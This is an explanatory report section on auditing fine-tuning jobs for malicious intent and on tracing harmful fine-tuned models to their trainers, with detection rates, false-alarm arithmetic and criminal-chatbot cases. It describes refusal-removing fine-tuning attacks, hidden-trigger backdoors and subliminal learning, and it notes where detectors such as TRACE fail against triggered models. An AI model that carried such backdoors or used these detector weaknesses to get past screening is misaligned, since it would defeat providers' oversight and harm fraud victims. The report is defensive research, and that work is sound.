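Checking examples together takes a lot of computation, because a file with 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs and a pattern may involve far more than two examples. Davies and colleagues warn about this computational burden and say such checks are prone to false alarms. Comparing data across accounts also conflicts with promises of confidentiality, such as Microsoft's promise of private workspaces. A provider could compare summaries or statistics without moving the files, but it would have to decide in advance which statistics matter.

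### An AI auditor that examines the whole job

Egler and colleagues tried to get around the limit by having an AI auditor investigate. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, which they gave instructions and tools but no special training. They chose it over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. Schulman worked at Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind Tinker, and Carlini worked at Anthropic, so both had a practical interest in the answer.

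The auditor could read lines from the training file and request a summary of the whole file, which a smaller model wrote by reading it in chunks. It could ask the model the same question before and after training and compare the answers. It could also write and run code, and test either version of the model on 330 harmful requests, the set Qi and colleagues used in 2023. Another tool let it adapt those requests to what it had noticed in the training file. For instance, if the auditor suspected from the examples that a certain phrase would switch off refusals, it could run the whole test with that phrase included.

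The auditor followed no set order and then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would choose a threshold and flag every job that reached it. A lower threshold catches more malicious jobs but also flags more harmless ones, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

The researchers replicated eight published attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and confirmed that each resulting model gave harmful answers. Some attacks concealed the harmful content, some hid a little of it in a large harmless file, and others relied on emergent misalignment. The researchers compared these with five harmless jobs chosen to be difficult. One taught a model Kashmiri, one concerned proteins and disease, one used insecure code as teaching material, and the other two used HelpSteer and Alpaca, a popular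 set of general instructions.

For each combination of tools, the auditor examined every job 20 times from scratch, which gave 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of malicious-job audits that flagged the job at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark alone | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
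| Questions to both models alone | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data alone | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus file summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

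With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of harmful training jobs at a 1% false positive rate, more than twice its rate with either the training data or the standard benchmark alone. Questioning the models without the data was nearly useless because the auditor had nothing to base its questions on. After reading some of the training file, it could often infer the purpose of the training and then confirm it by testing the finished model. It also learned to read some disguised text from the examples, which the researchers describe as an advance on what models could do in 2024.

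With access to all its tools, the auditor caught every attack at least some of the time. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though nothing in that output visibly expresses it, was the hardest to catch. The file summary enabled the auditor to catch the attack that hid a small amount of bad data in a large file, because an auditor that reads only a few dozen lines will probably miss the bad data.

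For the last row of the table, ten auditors each investigated the job, and an eleventh read their reports, made further checks and gave the final score. This raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%, apparently because a single auditor can fixate on a few odd examples.

The choice of model also affected detection. Given only the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude. Qwen 2.5 72B correctly gave harmless jobs low scores, but it also gave malicious jobs low scores because it couldn't draw out the harmful behaviour.

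#### How firm is the 56.2%?

At a threshold of 9, the auditor flagged 90 of the 160 malicious audits (56.2%) and one of the 100 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1%. The headline detection rate therefore depends on accepting a single false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it would leave only 10 malicious audits flagged, reducing the detection rate to 6.2%.

The result in the row with the file summary is fragile in the same way. That setup differs from the full one only in that it can't run code. It detected 4.2% at the 1% threshold, yet nearly matched the full setup at 5%. One or two harmless audits probably happened to get very high scores, since running code is unlikely to matter so much at one threshold and so little at the other.

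Even if the 100 audits of harmless jobs were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.03% to 5.4%. They weren't independent, because they covered only five jobs. If something in the Kashmiri file triggers a false alarm once, it may do so in all 20 audits of that file. A real service would have thousands of kinds of customers. Most would probably be easier to clear than these five, but a few would be more unusual than any of them.

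All eight attacks in the malicious half of the test had already appeared in research papers, so an auditor may do worse against new ones. The researchers suspect that Claude's training data included discussions of one type, which would explain its high scores on that type. Their attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker could succeed.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently, and harmless training can weaken refusals by accident. The auditor gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues point out that a good enough auditor can get even a harmless model to misbehave. The auditor is in effect judging whether a model is dangerous, while the study's labels record whether someone meant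 it to be.

### What the rates would mean for a real service

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. The true proportion at any company may be quite different, but malicious jobs are surely a small minority. If π is the proportion of malicious jobs, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

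If 0.1% of training jobs are malicious, and the auditor detects 56.2% of those and wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs, about 5% of the jobs it flags are malicious. In 100,000 jobs, it would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

| Check, at 1% false positives | Malicious jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
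| All tools | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| Ten audits combined | 51 | 999 | 4.8% |
| Training data alone | 23 | 999 | 2.3% |
| Standard benchmark alone | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

About 19 out of every 20 flagged customers would be innocent, so a flag justifies a closer look but not closing the account. This figure depends heavily on the assumed proportion of malicious jobs. If one job in 100 were malicious, about 36% of flags would be right. If one in 10,000 were, about 0.6% of flags would be right.

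The setups that produced no false alarms in testing could still produce many at scale. The adapted benchmark had a 45.3% detection rate and no false alarms in 100 audits, but even if the audits were independent, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, 99,900 harmless jobs would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

For half of its flags to be right, the auditor would have to keep its detection rate while wrongly flagging only about one harmless job in 1,800. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a much bigger study, in which the auditor checked about 5,300 different harmless jobs without a false alarm.

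#### What human reviewers would have to do

The automated part of an audit is cheap. An audit using the data and questions cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average training job in the study cost $120. Auditing 100,000 jobs this way would cost about $100,000, or more if the audits used all the tools. For very small jobs, such as the ten-example one that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, the audit would cost more than the training.

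Human review is the expensive part of screening. In the example, reviewers would face 1,055 flagged jobs, which would take one person roughly a year at two hours each. Disguised cases may take longer. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing competitions in which some teams failed to find a model's hidden biases after tens of researcher-hours. At 20 hours per job, the provider would need more than ten full-time reviewers, and honest customers would have to wait.

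A reviewer would start with the auditor's report, read the examples it cited, and repeat its questions on both models. For many flagged jobs, it would then make sense to ask the customer what the model is for. The reviewer would then decide whether to release the model, repair its refusals, or block its deployment. The Kashmiri job is a good candidate for repair. Ayala's classifier might need an exception, since a model that labels violent text has to process it. Whatever the decision, an employee would read a customer's private data, which some customers have paid to avoid.

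A second automatic check could reduce the number of flagged jobs. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, flagging only the jobs that failed both would leave about 32 malicious jobs and ten harmless ones. Three quarters of the flags would be correct, but the provider would miss 68 of the 100 malicious jobs. The mistakes wouldn't be independent if both checks reacted to the same odd feature of a file, so the second check should use different evidence.

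Linking jobs by customer would also help detect repeated misuse. If audits were independent, someone who submitted three malicious jobs would have about a 92% chance of being flagged at least once, but an honest customer with 20 jobs would have an 18% chance. A provider should therefore consider each customer's flags relative to how much they train. Counting flags doesn't help if a person can open a new account for every job.

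### Newer detectors

Egler and colleagues expected auditors to do better with access to a model's internals, and several groups pursued that idea in 2026. Using stronger models to read the training data also helps. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that recent models reliably flagged several older disguised attacks that OpenAI's moderation tool had missed, but nearly all of these models missed a newer attack.

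*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe what it has learned. The researchers tested it on nine covertly trained models whose training data might not have revealed the hidden behaviour. Although the adapter had not been trained on models of this kind, the models mentioned the hidden behaviour in 7% to 28% of their answers. A second step condensed the answers into a list of the five most likely behaviours, and the test counted as a success if any of the five was right. Such a list would give a human reviewer a useful lead, but it would not be enough to prove anyone guilty.

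*Diff Mining* compares the original and retrained models' predictions on a fixed collection of text to find which words the training made more likely. A reviewer could use the results to decide where to look, without having to guess the right question to ask the model.

The most impressive figures come from a method called TRACE, which needs neither the training data nor any conversation with the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, start from the change in the weights, ΔW, which is the retrained model's weights minus the original's. They first train reference models on purely harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. Averaging the weight changes gives a typical harmful change, μ_C, and a typical harmless one, μ_N, which gives refusals and ordinary tasks equal influence. They then approximate an unknown model's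 change as a mixture of the two:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

where neither γ can be negative. The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), the harmful part's share of the mixture. It runs from 0 to 1, although it doesn't directly estimate the percentage of harmful examples. Four to eight reference models of each type were enough, and a provider could easily train those.

In one test of TRACE, pairs of models were trained on the same harmful requests, but one learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE's scores separated the compliant models from the refusing ones almost perfectly. A content filter would find similar requests in both training files, so TRACE might clear some of the honest customers that a filter stops. TRACE also worked on kinds of data that the reference models had never seen, and on full fine-tuning as well as adapters.

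The researchers measure each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful model above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Across four tests, TRACE's AUROC ranged from 0.911 to 1.000.

TRACE did much worse with models that misbehave only in response to a hidden trigger. It scored 0.232 on these models, so it tended to rank the harmful ones as safer than the harmless ones. Adding reference models with that type of trigger raised the score to a still mediocre 0.721, and a provider can only add references for attacks it knows about. The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 32 billion weights. Because the score measures resemblance to openly harmful training, TRACE may also miss a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after training on harmless data.

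Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *CANARY* (2026), which compares a model's internal activity before and after training, reports a perfect AUROC of 1.000 when only 1% of the training data is harmful. When Bao and colleagues ran CANARY on their own models, it scored between 0.661 and 0.734. They may have implemented CANARY, a rival to their own method, less well than its inventors did, or their models may be harder to screen. Either way, a detector's published score may not hold for a provider's own customers.

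The tests are also small for a provider's needs. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for models that someone has poisoned by planting bad examples in the training data. In its test on full fine-tuning, it identified the affected task in 15 of the 16 models where the poisoning had clearly worked, and raised no false alarms on 18 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 15%.

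## Why it is hard to identify who trained a model

A harmful model may get past a provider's checks, and a model trained at home doesn't go through any. After such a model does damage, an investigator has to trace an output, such as a fraudulent email, to the model that generated it. The investigator then has to trace the model to its training job, the job to the account used to order it, and the account to a person through payment and network records.

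Each step depends on the one before it, so the chances of success multiply. An investigator who succeeded 80% of the time at each of these five steps would reach the person about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The real rates are unknown and surely vary a lot, but a lack of evidence at any one step can stop the inquiry. On a hosted service, the first and last steps are usually the weakest. For a model trained at home, the steps in between may have left no records either.

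### From a harmful output to a model

Text copied from a chatbot has no metadata attached, unlike a digital photograph, which often records the camera's make and the time it was taken. Statistical tests can sometimes identify a model from its answers, as the next section explains, but they usually require many answers or access to the model itself. The victim of a fraud may have only a single email.

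A hosted provider can search its logs for the text of an email. If a model typically gave each token it wrote a probability of one half, its chance of writing a particular 50-token passage would be 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. A word-for-word match in the provider's stored outputs would therefore be very unlikely to be a coincidence, unless the passage was boilerplate. A match still wouldn't prove that the model composed the text, because a user could have pasted it in for correction. An exact search would also miss the email if the sender rewrote it before sending it.

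The search also depends on the provider having kept the output. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all published accounts of tracing misuse, discussed below, but none gives a retention period for the logs. If a provider deleted its logs after 30 days, a victim who reported a fraud after two months would be too late, unless the provider had already flagged the exchange and saved it.

Investigators can gather more evidence when the harmful model is itself for sale, because they can get access to it and test it with prompts. Simonovich (2025), a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, did this with two chatbots that criminals sold under the same brand name. One was a wrapper, software that passes a user's requests to somebody else's model with extra instructions added. Its responses identified the underlying model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and later revealed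 its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation.

The other chatbot's system prompt mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and the chatbot gave details of its internal design that fit Mixtral. Simonovich was highly confident that Mixtral was the base model. He thought the seller had probably fine-tuned it on criminal material, but he had no direct evidence of that.

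The Grok wrapper would be much easier to trace than the Mixtral chatbot, because every request to it passed through a commercial service and was tied to an account. The Mixtral chatbot could have run on any rented or private machine, and Mistral AI would have had no record of it.

Other criminal services have turned out to rely on existing models. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that the research group ThreatDown examined the code of a chatbot marketed to criminals and found that it ran on rented access to an existing model, though the seller had implied it was independent. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes another platform, whose operators assembled it from several legitimate models and a 1,000-token system prompt. An investigator therefore has to establish whether anyone trained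 a model for the service at all, since the operator may only have built a wrapper around existing ones.

#### A possible case of hosted fine-tuning

One criminal service may have involved fine-tuning on a major provider's own computers. Its seller advertised a self-contained model on private servers for $300 a month. When Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of the security company Trend Micro questioned the chatbot, its replies repeatedly described it as based on Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's infrastructure. The replies also described a fine-tuning dataset meant to remove its restrictions and give it a dark, flirtatious personality. The researchers concluded that the service seemed to rely, at least in part, on a fine-tuned Gemini Pro.

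The evidence for the fine-tuning is thin. The chatbot's description of its training data closely matched its system prompt, so it may have been restating its instructions. Google told the researchers that the service had accessed Google's models in violation of company policies, but the statement didn't mention fine-tuning. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the service relied on several commercial products, including Gemini, and was not a custom AI. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service but didn't publicly name whoever ran them.

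If the seller did fine-tune Gemini, Google would have had the training file and the job record, and this would be the closest public case to misuse of a hosted fine-tuning service.

#### Services that investigators can't identify

Questioning a chatbot doesn't always reveal which model it runs on. In August 2026, a pseudonymous seller advertised an uncensored AI service on a hacking forum. According to Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, the seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos, which published its findings that September in *Devil’s advocate?*, couldn't verify this. It suspected, with low confidence, that the service was built on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

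Sophos got a response to a request for malware, including source code, but didn't run the code. It warned that many supposedly proprietary services probably consist of fine-tuned open models, system prompts or software that coordinates existing models. This makes fine-tuning plausible here, but Sophos didn't show that it had happened. The seller had joined the forum in April and written 21 posts, so an investigator would have had little history to study.

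Attempts to identify the model behind an application seem to fail often. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 188 web applications that appeared to offer uncensored text generation. The researchers studied settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, but identified underlying models for only 65 of the applications. One operator had renamed two open-weight models, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to conceal the models' origins.

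### From the model to the training job

On a hosted service, the provider can usually find the job that produced a fine-tuned model easily, because each request includes the model's name and the provider can use it to look up the job's record. The provider presumably keeps that record for at least as long as the customer can use the model, since it needs the record to run the service. The training file may not last as long, because the customer may be able to have it deleted.

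Identifying who trained a model is harder if the customer downloaded the trained weights. The provider still has a record of the training job, but an investigator who finds a copy of the model elsewhere has to connect it to that record. If the provider kept its own copy of the weights, comparing the two files would quickly confirm an exact duplicate, but many copies aren't exact duplicates.

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on a large public model library, counting models that never had safety training as well as models that had it removed. About 75% were compressed copies, usually made by rounding the weights so that the model would take up less memory. People do this for ordinary reasons, but it changes the numbers throughout the file. The person who uploaded a copy may also have had nothing to do with training the original.

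Another 744 of the models came from merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. One of them combined six others in three successive stages. Such a model may not come from a single training job, and the person who merged it may not have trained any of its parts. Lin and colleagues also found that a third of the uncensored models had spread to five other platforms, so an investigator may find a model on a page several steps removed from its maker.

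The descriptions of these models help only when uploaders choose to fill them in. The researchers linked 1,620 models to training or fine-tuning, but only 637 models listed the datasets involved. An upload date also helps little, because the maker could have trained the model the previous day or the previous year.

When someone trains a model at home, the best evidence is on their computer, which may hold the data, the training program and earlier versions of the model. Police could seize that computer, but they would first have to identify the trainer. If the trainer rented processors from a cloud company, the company's billing records would help only an investigator who already had some reason to look at that customer, since many people rent the same machines for legitimate work.

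### From the job to an account

A job record shows which account ordered the training, but someone other than the account's owner may have ordered it. Programs usually access an AI service with an API key, a string of characters they send with each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. The service treats anyone who has the key as the customer. If someone used a stolen key to start a training job, the record would show the victim's account.

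Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that criminals steal API keys from poorly secured AI software and resell them. Several buyers may use the same key. The legitimate customer pays for their usage and may not notice the theft until an unexpected bill arrives.

Resellers add another layer between the provider and the user. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes intermediaries that pool accounts and send many people's requests through one service. Other groups automate account creation. The provider sees the intermediary's traffic, but the intermediary may be the only one who knows which customer sent a particular request, if it keeps records at all. Google suggests that providers look for network patterns typical of these intermediaries. This could expose the arrangement but still not identify everyone who uses it.

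#### How Anthropic linked thousands of accounts

The largest published example of tracing people across accounts involves distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without fine-tuning the original. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on its answers.

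The traffic averaged only about 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. Thousands of similar requests targeted the same narrow abilities, and in DeepSeek's case the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Some of the traffic came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

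Anthropic then identified the companies using network addresses and request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

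The evidence is detailed, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The charge against DeepSeek has some additional support because OpenAI, another competitor, had made a similar accusation against it to a US congressional committee, according to Just Security.

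The methods would probably work less well against someone who fine-tuned one harmful model. Anthropic had millions of exchanges to search for patterns. A small fine-tuning job might involve one uploaded file and a few hundred later requests, all from one account. The provider could examine the file, but would have very little repeated behaviour to connect the account to anything else.

### Payment and network records

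Payment records can connect an account to a legal identity. The AI provider has the invoice, and a card company or bank has the customer's details. Businesses generally keep financial records for years because tax and accounting rules require it, so these records may outlast the logs of what the customer asked the model. Payment records are less useful if the customer used a stolen card or somebody else's account.

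Buyers of a criminal chatbot pay the seller, who may pay a company for access to a model. The $300 service accepted only cryptocurrency from buyers. Even if an investigator traced those payments to the seller or the customers, they would not necessarily reveal who trained the model. The seller's bill from a model provider would be a better lead to the seller, but a seller who runs an open-weight model on a private machine has no such bill.

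Each request to an AI provider comes from an IP address, a number that identifies a connection to the internet. The provider may log the address and the time, and the internet company may know which subscriber was using the address then. How long internet companies keep this information varies by country and company, and they usually require a legal order before they disclose it. The address may also belong to an intermediary, or many people at an office or university may share it.

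Any one of these clues may be weak, but several together can be convincing. To use invented figures, suppose that one pair of accounts in 10,000 has the same operator, and that a shared network address is 200 times as likely if the operator is the same. A shared address would raise the probability of a common operator from 0.01% to only about 2%. If the accounts also shared a payment card, and that was 5,000 times as likely with a common operator, the probability would rise to about 99%. This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, which they may not be, since two colleagues in the same office could easily share both an address and a company card.

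### From the records to a person

Providers and police can sometimes trace activity on an AI service to a named person. *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a criminal charge that followed Anthropic's referral of alleged threats in a Claude chat. *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detection of alleged threats led to an FBI referral and an arrest. Fake accounts don't always prevent identification. *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covers xAI's lawsuit against a man it accused of creating fake accounts to generate images of child sexual abuse.

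The people in these cases used hosted AI services and did not train models. The cases show that the last steps can succeed when a provider has records and the police investigate. A fine-tuning case would add a problem, since the person making the harmful requests may not have trained the model.

Some criminal services offer to train a model for a buyer. The service that Sophos examined advertised private models trained on the buyer's own data, and the $300 service included custom fine-tuning in a package costing $2,500 a year. The buyer would supply the data and decide what the model should learn, but the seller would run the training, so training records might lead to the seller instead of the buyer.

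#### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft's action against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how investigators can identify the people behind pseudonyms. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members found customers' exposed credentials in public sources and used them to enter accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services could do and resold access. The buyers made sexual images, including non-consensual ones of celebrities. Malpedia, a reference database on cyber threats, identifies the image generator as OpenAI's DALL-E in its entry *Storm-2139*. Neither source mentions fine-tuning.

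Microsoft divided the people involved into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. The requests came from the accounts of customers whose credentials the group had stolen, so an investigator who stopped at the account holder would have blamed a victim of the theft.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court, which allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. After the filings became public in January, group members began discussing the defendants' identities in channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Some posts discussed one member's real first name and linked to a LinkedIn profile. Several suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others in the group.

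In February 2025 Microsoft named four people it located in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft doesn't explain exactly how it identified each person. Its published evidence suggests that the members' carelessness and accusations helped, although an accusation from a rival isn't proof. The lawsuit and the website seizure seem to have prompted people to talk, which technical records alone would not have done.

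### The same misuse on a hosted service and at home

The evidence available to investigators depends partly on where the model was trained. Suppose someone removes a model's refusals and uses it to write fraudulent emails, and police collect 200 of the emails from victims. In one version, the person fine-tunes a closed model on a hosted service, using a personal account and payment card. In the other, the person downloads an open-weight model, trains an adapter on a home computer and runs the modified model there. The table lists what investigators could obtain in each case.

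| Evidence | Hosted service | Home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the emails | The provider's stored outputs, if it still has them | Nothing outside the trainer's computer |
| The harmful model | The provider's copy | The trainer's copy, or a published one if it exists |
| Training job | Base model, dates and job number | Any files left on the trainer's computer |
| Training data | The uploaded file, if the provider still has it | The trainer's copy, if it survives |
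| Account | The customer's organisation and perhaps the individual user | Perhaps a download account at a model library |
| Payment | Card and billing details | Perhaps a receipt for ordinary computer equipment |
| Network records | Addresses used for the upload, the training and later requests | Perhaps the address used to download the base model |
| Way to stop further use | The provider disables the model | Police seize the computer, if no copies have spread |

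A model fine-tuned through a provider's hosted service is far easier to trace. One match between an email and the provider's logs could lead investigators to the model, the job, the training file and the account. They could then ask the bank and the internet company for the customer's identity. If the account was stolen, a name would be harder to find, but they would still have the file, the times and the network addresses. They could also test the model and perhaps learn from the file whether the person had meant to remove its refusals.

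In the home case, the person investigators are trying to find has nearly all the useful evidence. A download record for the base model wouldn't narrow the search much. Lin and colleagues found 25 uncensored models with more than a million downloads each, so downloading one of them doesn't suggest that someone wrote these emails. Investigators would have to rely on other evidence, such as the accounts that sent the emails or the bank accounts that received the victims' money. Those might identify the fraudster without revealing how the model was made.

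A service that lets customers download their trained weights falls between these cases. The provider would have records of the training but not of the emails, which the customer would have produced elsewhere. If investigators later obtained a copy of the model, the provider might be able to match it to a training job. Without a copy, the training records could exist without anyone knowing to look for them.

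#### Will misuse stay where the records are?

People who want to avoid a provider's scrutiny have a reason to run models themselves. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin says an attacker can run and fine-tune an open model with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of how attackers use AI, describes an attacker who switched from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

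Until recently, criminals had a strong reason to stay with commercial services. Sancho and colleagues argued that locally run models couldn't match what the major providers offered, and in February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group still found that criminals "struggle to develop custom models". That reason seems to be weakening. Axios reports two evaluations in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as leading US models on certain cybersecurity tasks. Better tracing on hosted services may therefore push some of the more capable offenders towards models that leave no records with a provider. Others will probably stay because hosted services are easier to use.

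### Has anyone publicly identified a trainer?

There appears to be no public case in which investigators used a harmful text model's training records to identify the person who fine-tuned it. The real cases described here provide little direct evidence about fine-tuning.

| Case | Evidence of fine-tuning | Who investigators identified |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | None reported; the group used stolen access | Four people publicly, and others whom Microsoft didn't name |
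| Fraudulent Claude accounts | None of Claude; its answers allegedly trained other models | Three companies, and some unnamed researchers |
| Service that Sophos examined | Possible, but not shown | A pseudonymous seller |
| Chatbot based on Grok | None shown; it was a wrapper | A pseudonymous seller |
| Chatbot based on Mixtral | Suspected, but not shown | A pseudonymous seller |
| $300 service using Gemini | Inferred from the chatbot's answers; Google didn't confirm it | Accounts and projects, but no publicly named person |

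The nearest exception is the programmer behind an early criminal chatbot. Krebs on Security (2023), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, identified him in August 2023. The programmer had said on a hacking forum that his name was Rafael and he came from Portugal. The forum linked his current account to an older nickname. The same nickname appeared on a TikTok account, which led to an Instagram account under his full name. When Krebs contacted him, he agreed to discuss the project.

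None of this required analyzing the model, and the same methods could have identified him if he had been selling stolen passwords. He said the service had used GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, and that its large dataset set it apart. This suggests fine-tuning, but he didn't say outright that he had fine-tuned the model. He also said he did only 30% to 35% of the work and credited other programmers with the rest, so even his interview doesn't establish who did any training. According to Simonovich, the service closed on the day the article appeared.

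Some makers of uncensored models identify themselves. Lin and colleagues mention companies that openly publish such models for offensive cybersecurity, which can include legitimate testing of a client's defences. A company's name on a model shows who claims responsibility for it, but not who used a particular copy to commit a crime.

Someone may have traced a trainer without making it public. Providers often close accounts without naming their owners, and police may keep an identification secret while they investigate, as Microsoft did with its two American suspects. But no public case shows how well training records would work as evidence against a person who denied making the model.

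## What a model's weights and answers reveal about its origin

When records are missing, an investigator may still be able to examine the harmful model itself. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining did, so a fine-tuned model keeps many traits of its base model. Researchers call a trait a fingerprint if it lets them recognise a model or its descendants. Some fingerprints arise naturally during training, and developers plant others. A lineage test uses a fingerprint to judge whether one model descends from another.

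These tests matter most for open-weight models. The provider of a closed model already records which base each customer tuned, though it might use a lineage test to check whether an anonymous chatbot runs on its model.

### Lineage testing as a hypothesis test

In a lineage test, the investigator starts by assuming that the suspect model is unrelated to a particular base model. The investigator then chooses a measure of similarity, applies it to many pairs of models known to be unrelated, and notes the range of scores. If the suspect and the base score well above that range, the two models are probably related.

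Suppose an investigator gives pairs of models the same 1,000 unfinished sentences and measures the share that both continue with the same word. In this invented example, 99 unrelated pairs score between 0.31 and 0.52. A stripped model found online scores 0.68 against a popular base model, higher than all 99. An unrelated model would have a 1% chance of ranking first out of 100. A second suspect scores 0.49, and six of the unrelated pairs score at least that high. An unrelated model would have a (6 + 1)/100, or 7%, chance of ranking that high, so this score is only weak evidence of a relationship.

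Testing a suspect model against more base models makes a false match more likely. If an investigator tests it against 50 unrelated base models, and each comparison independently has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Scores for unrelated pairs of models are essential for comparison because unrelated models may also score high. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested an older measure that compares how widely the weights vary in each layer. It gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B a similarity of 0.95, although Meta and Mistral AI trained them independently. Two sizes of Google's Gemma scored only 0.57.

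Even when the probability is very low, an investigator can rule out only the assumption that the models are unrelated. Descent could explain the similarity, but so could other causes, such as training on the same text.

### Comparing the weights

An investigator who has both models' files can compare their weights directly. Chen, Shang and Liu reduce each model to a set of curves. For each large matrix W in each layer, they compute

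t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

The σ's are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along different directions. Researchers call the full list a spectrum, hence the name "spectral fingerprint". The formula gives the same result as taking the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared weights, so it is quick to compute.

For each type of matrix, the method plots t as a curve from the first layer to the last. If two models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter curve to the length of the longer one. The similarity score is the correlation between the two models' curves, averaged over the types of matrix. A score of 1 means that the curves rise and fall together exactly.

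| Relationship between the models | Pairs | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 27 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Successive generations (Qwen2.5 and Qwen3) | 4 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Same series, different sizes | 10 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Same base, with different further training | 20 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The new method clearly separates models that share a base from all others. Two older weight comparisons also separated them perfectly from same-series models, so identifying the base looks fairly easy when both models' weight files are available and nobody has tried to disguise the suspect model. The new method is better than the older ones at recognising models from the same series that don't share weights. Its AUROC for telling these from independent models was 0.850, compared with 0.655 for the best older method and 0.5 for guessing.

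The shared-base score also stays high after common changes to a model. It stayed at 0.999 or above after the researchers compressed a model to four bits per weight, removed up to 30% of the weights, or merged two models with the same base. This is useful because most of the uncensored models in the survey described earlier were compressed copies. The score for models in the same series is less dependable. Adding slight random noise to the weights cut the score for the two sizes of Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03, while every shared-base score stayed at 0.998 or above. The researchers reported no test on a model altered to hide its origin.

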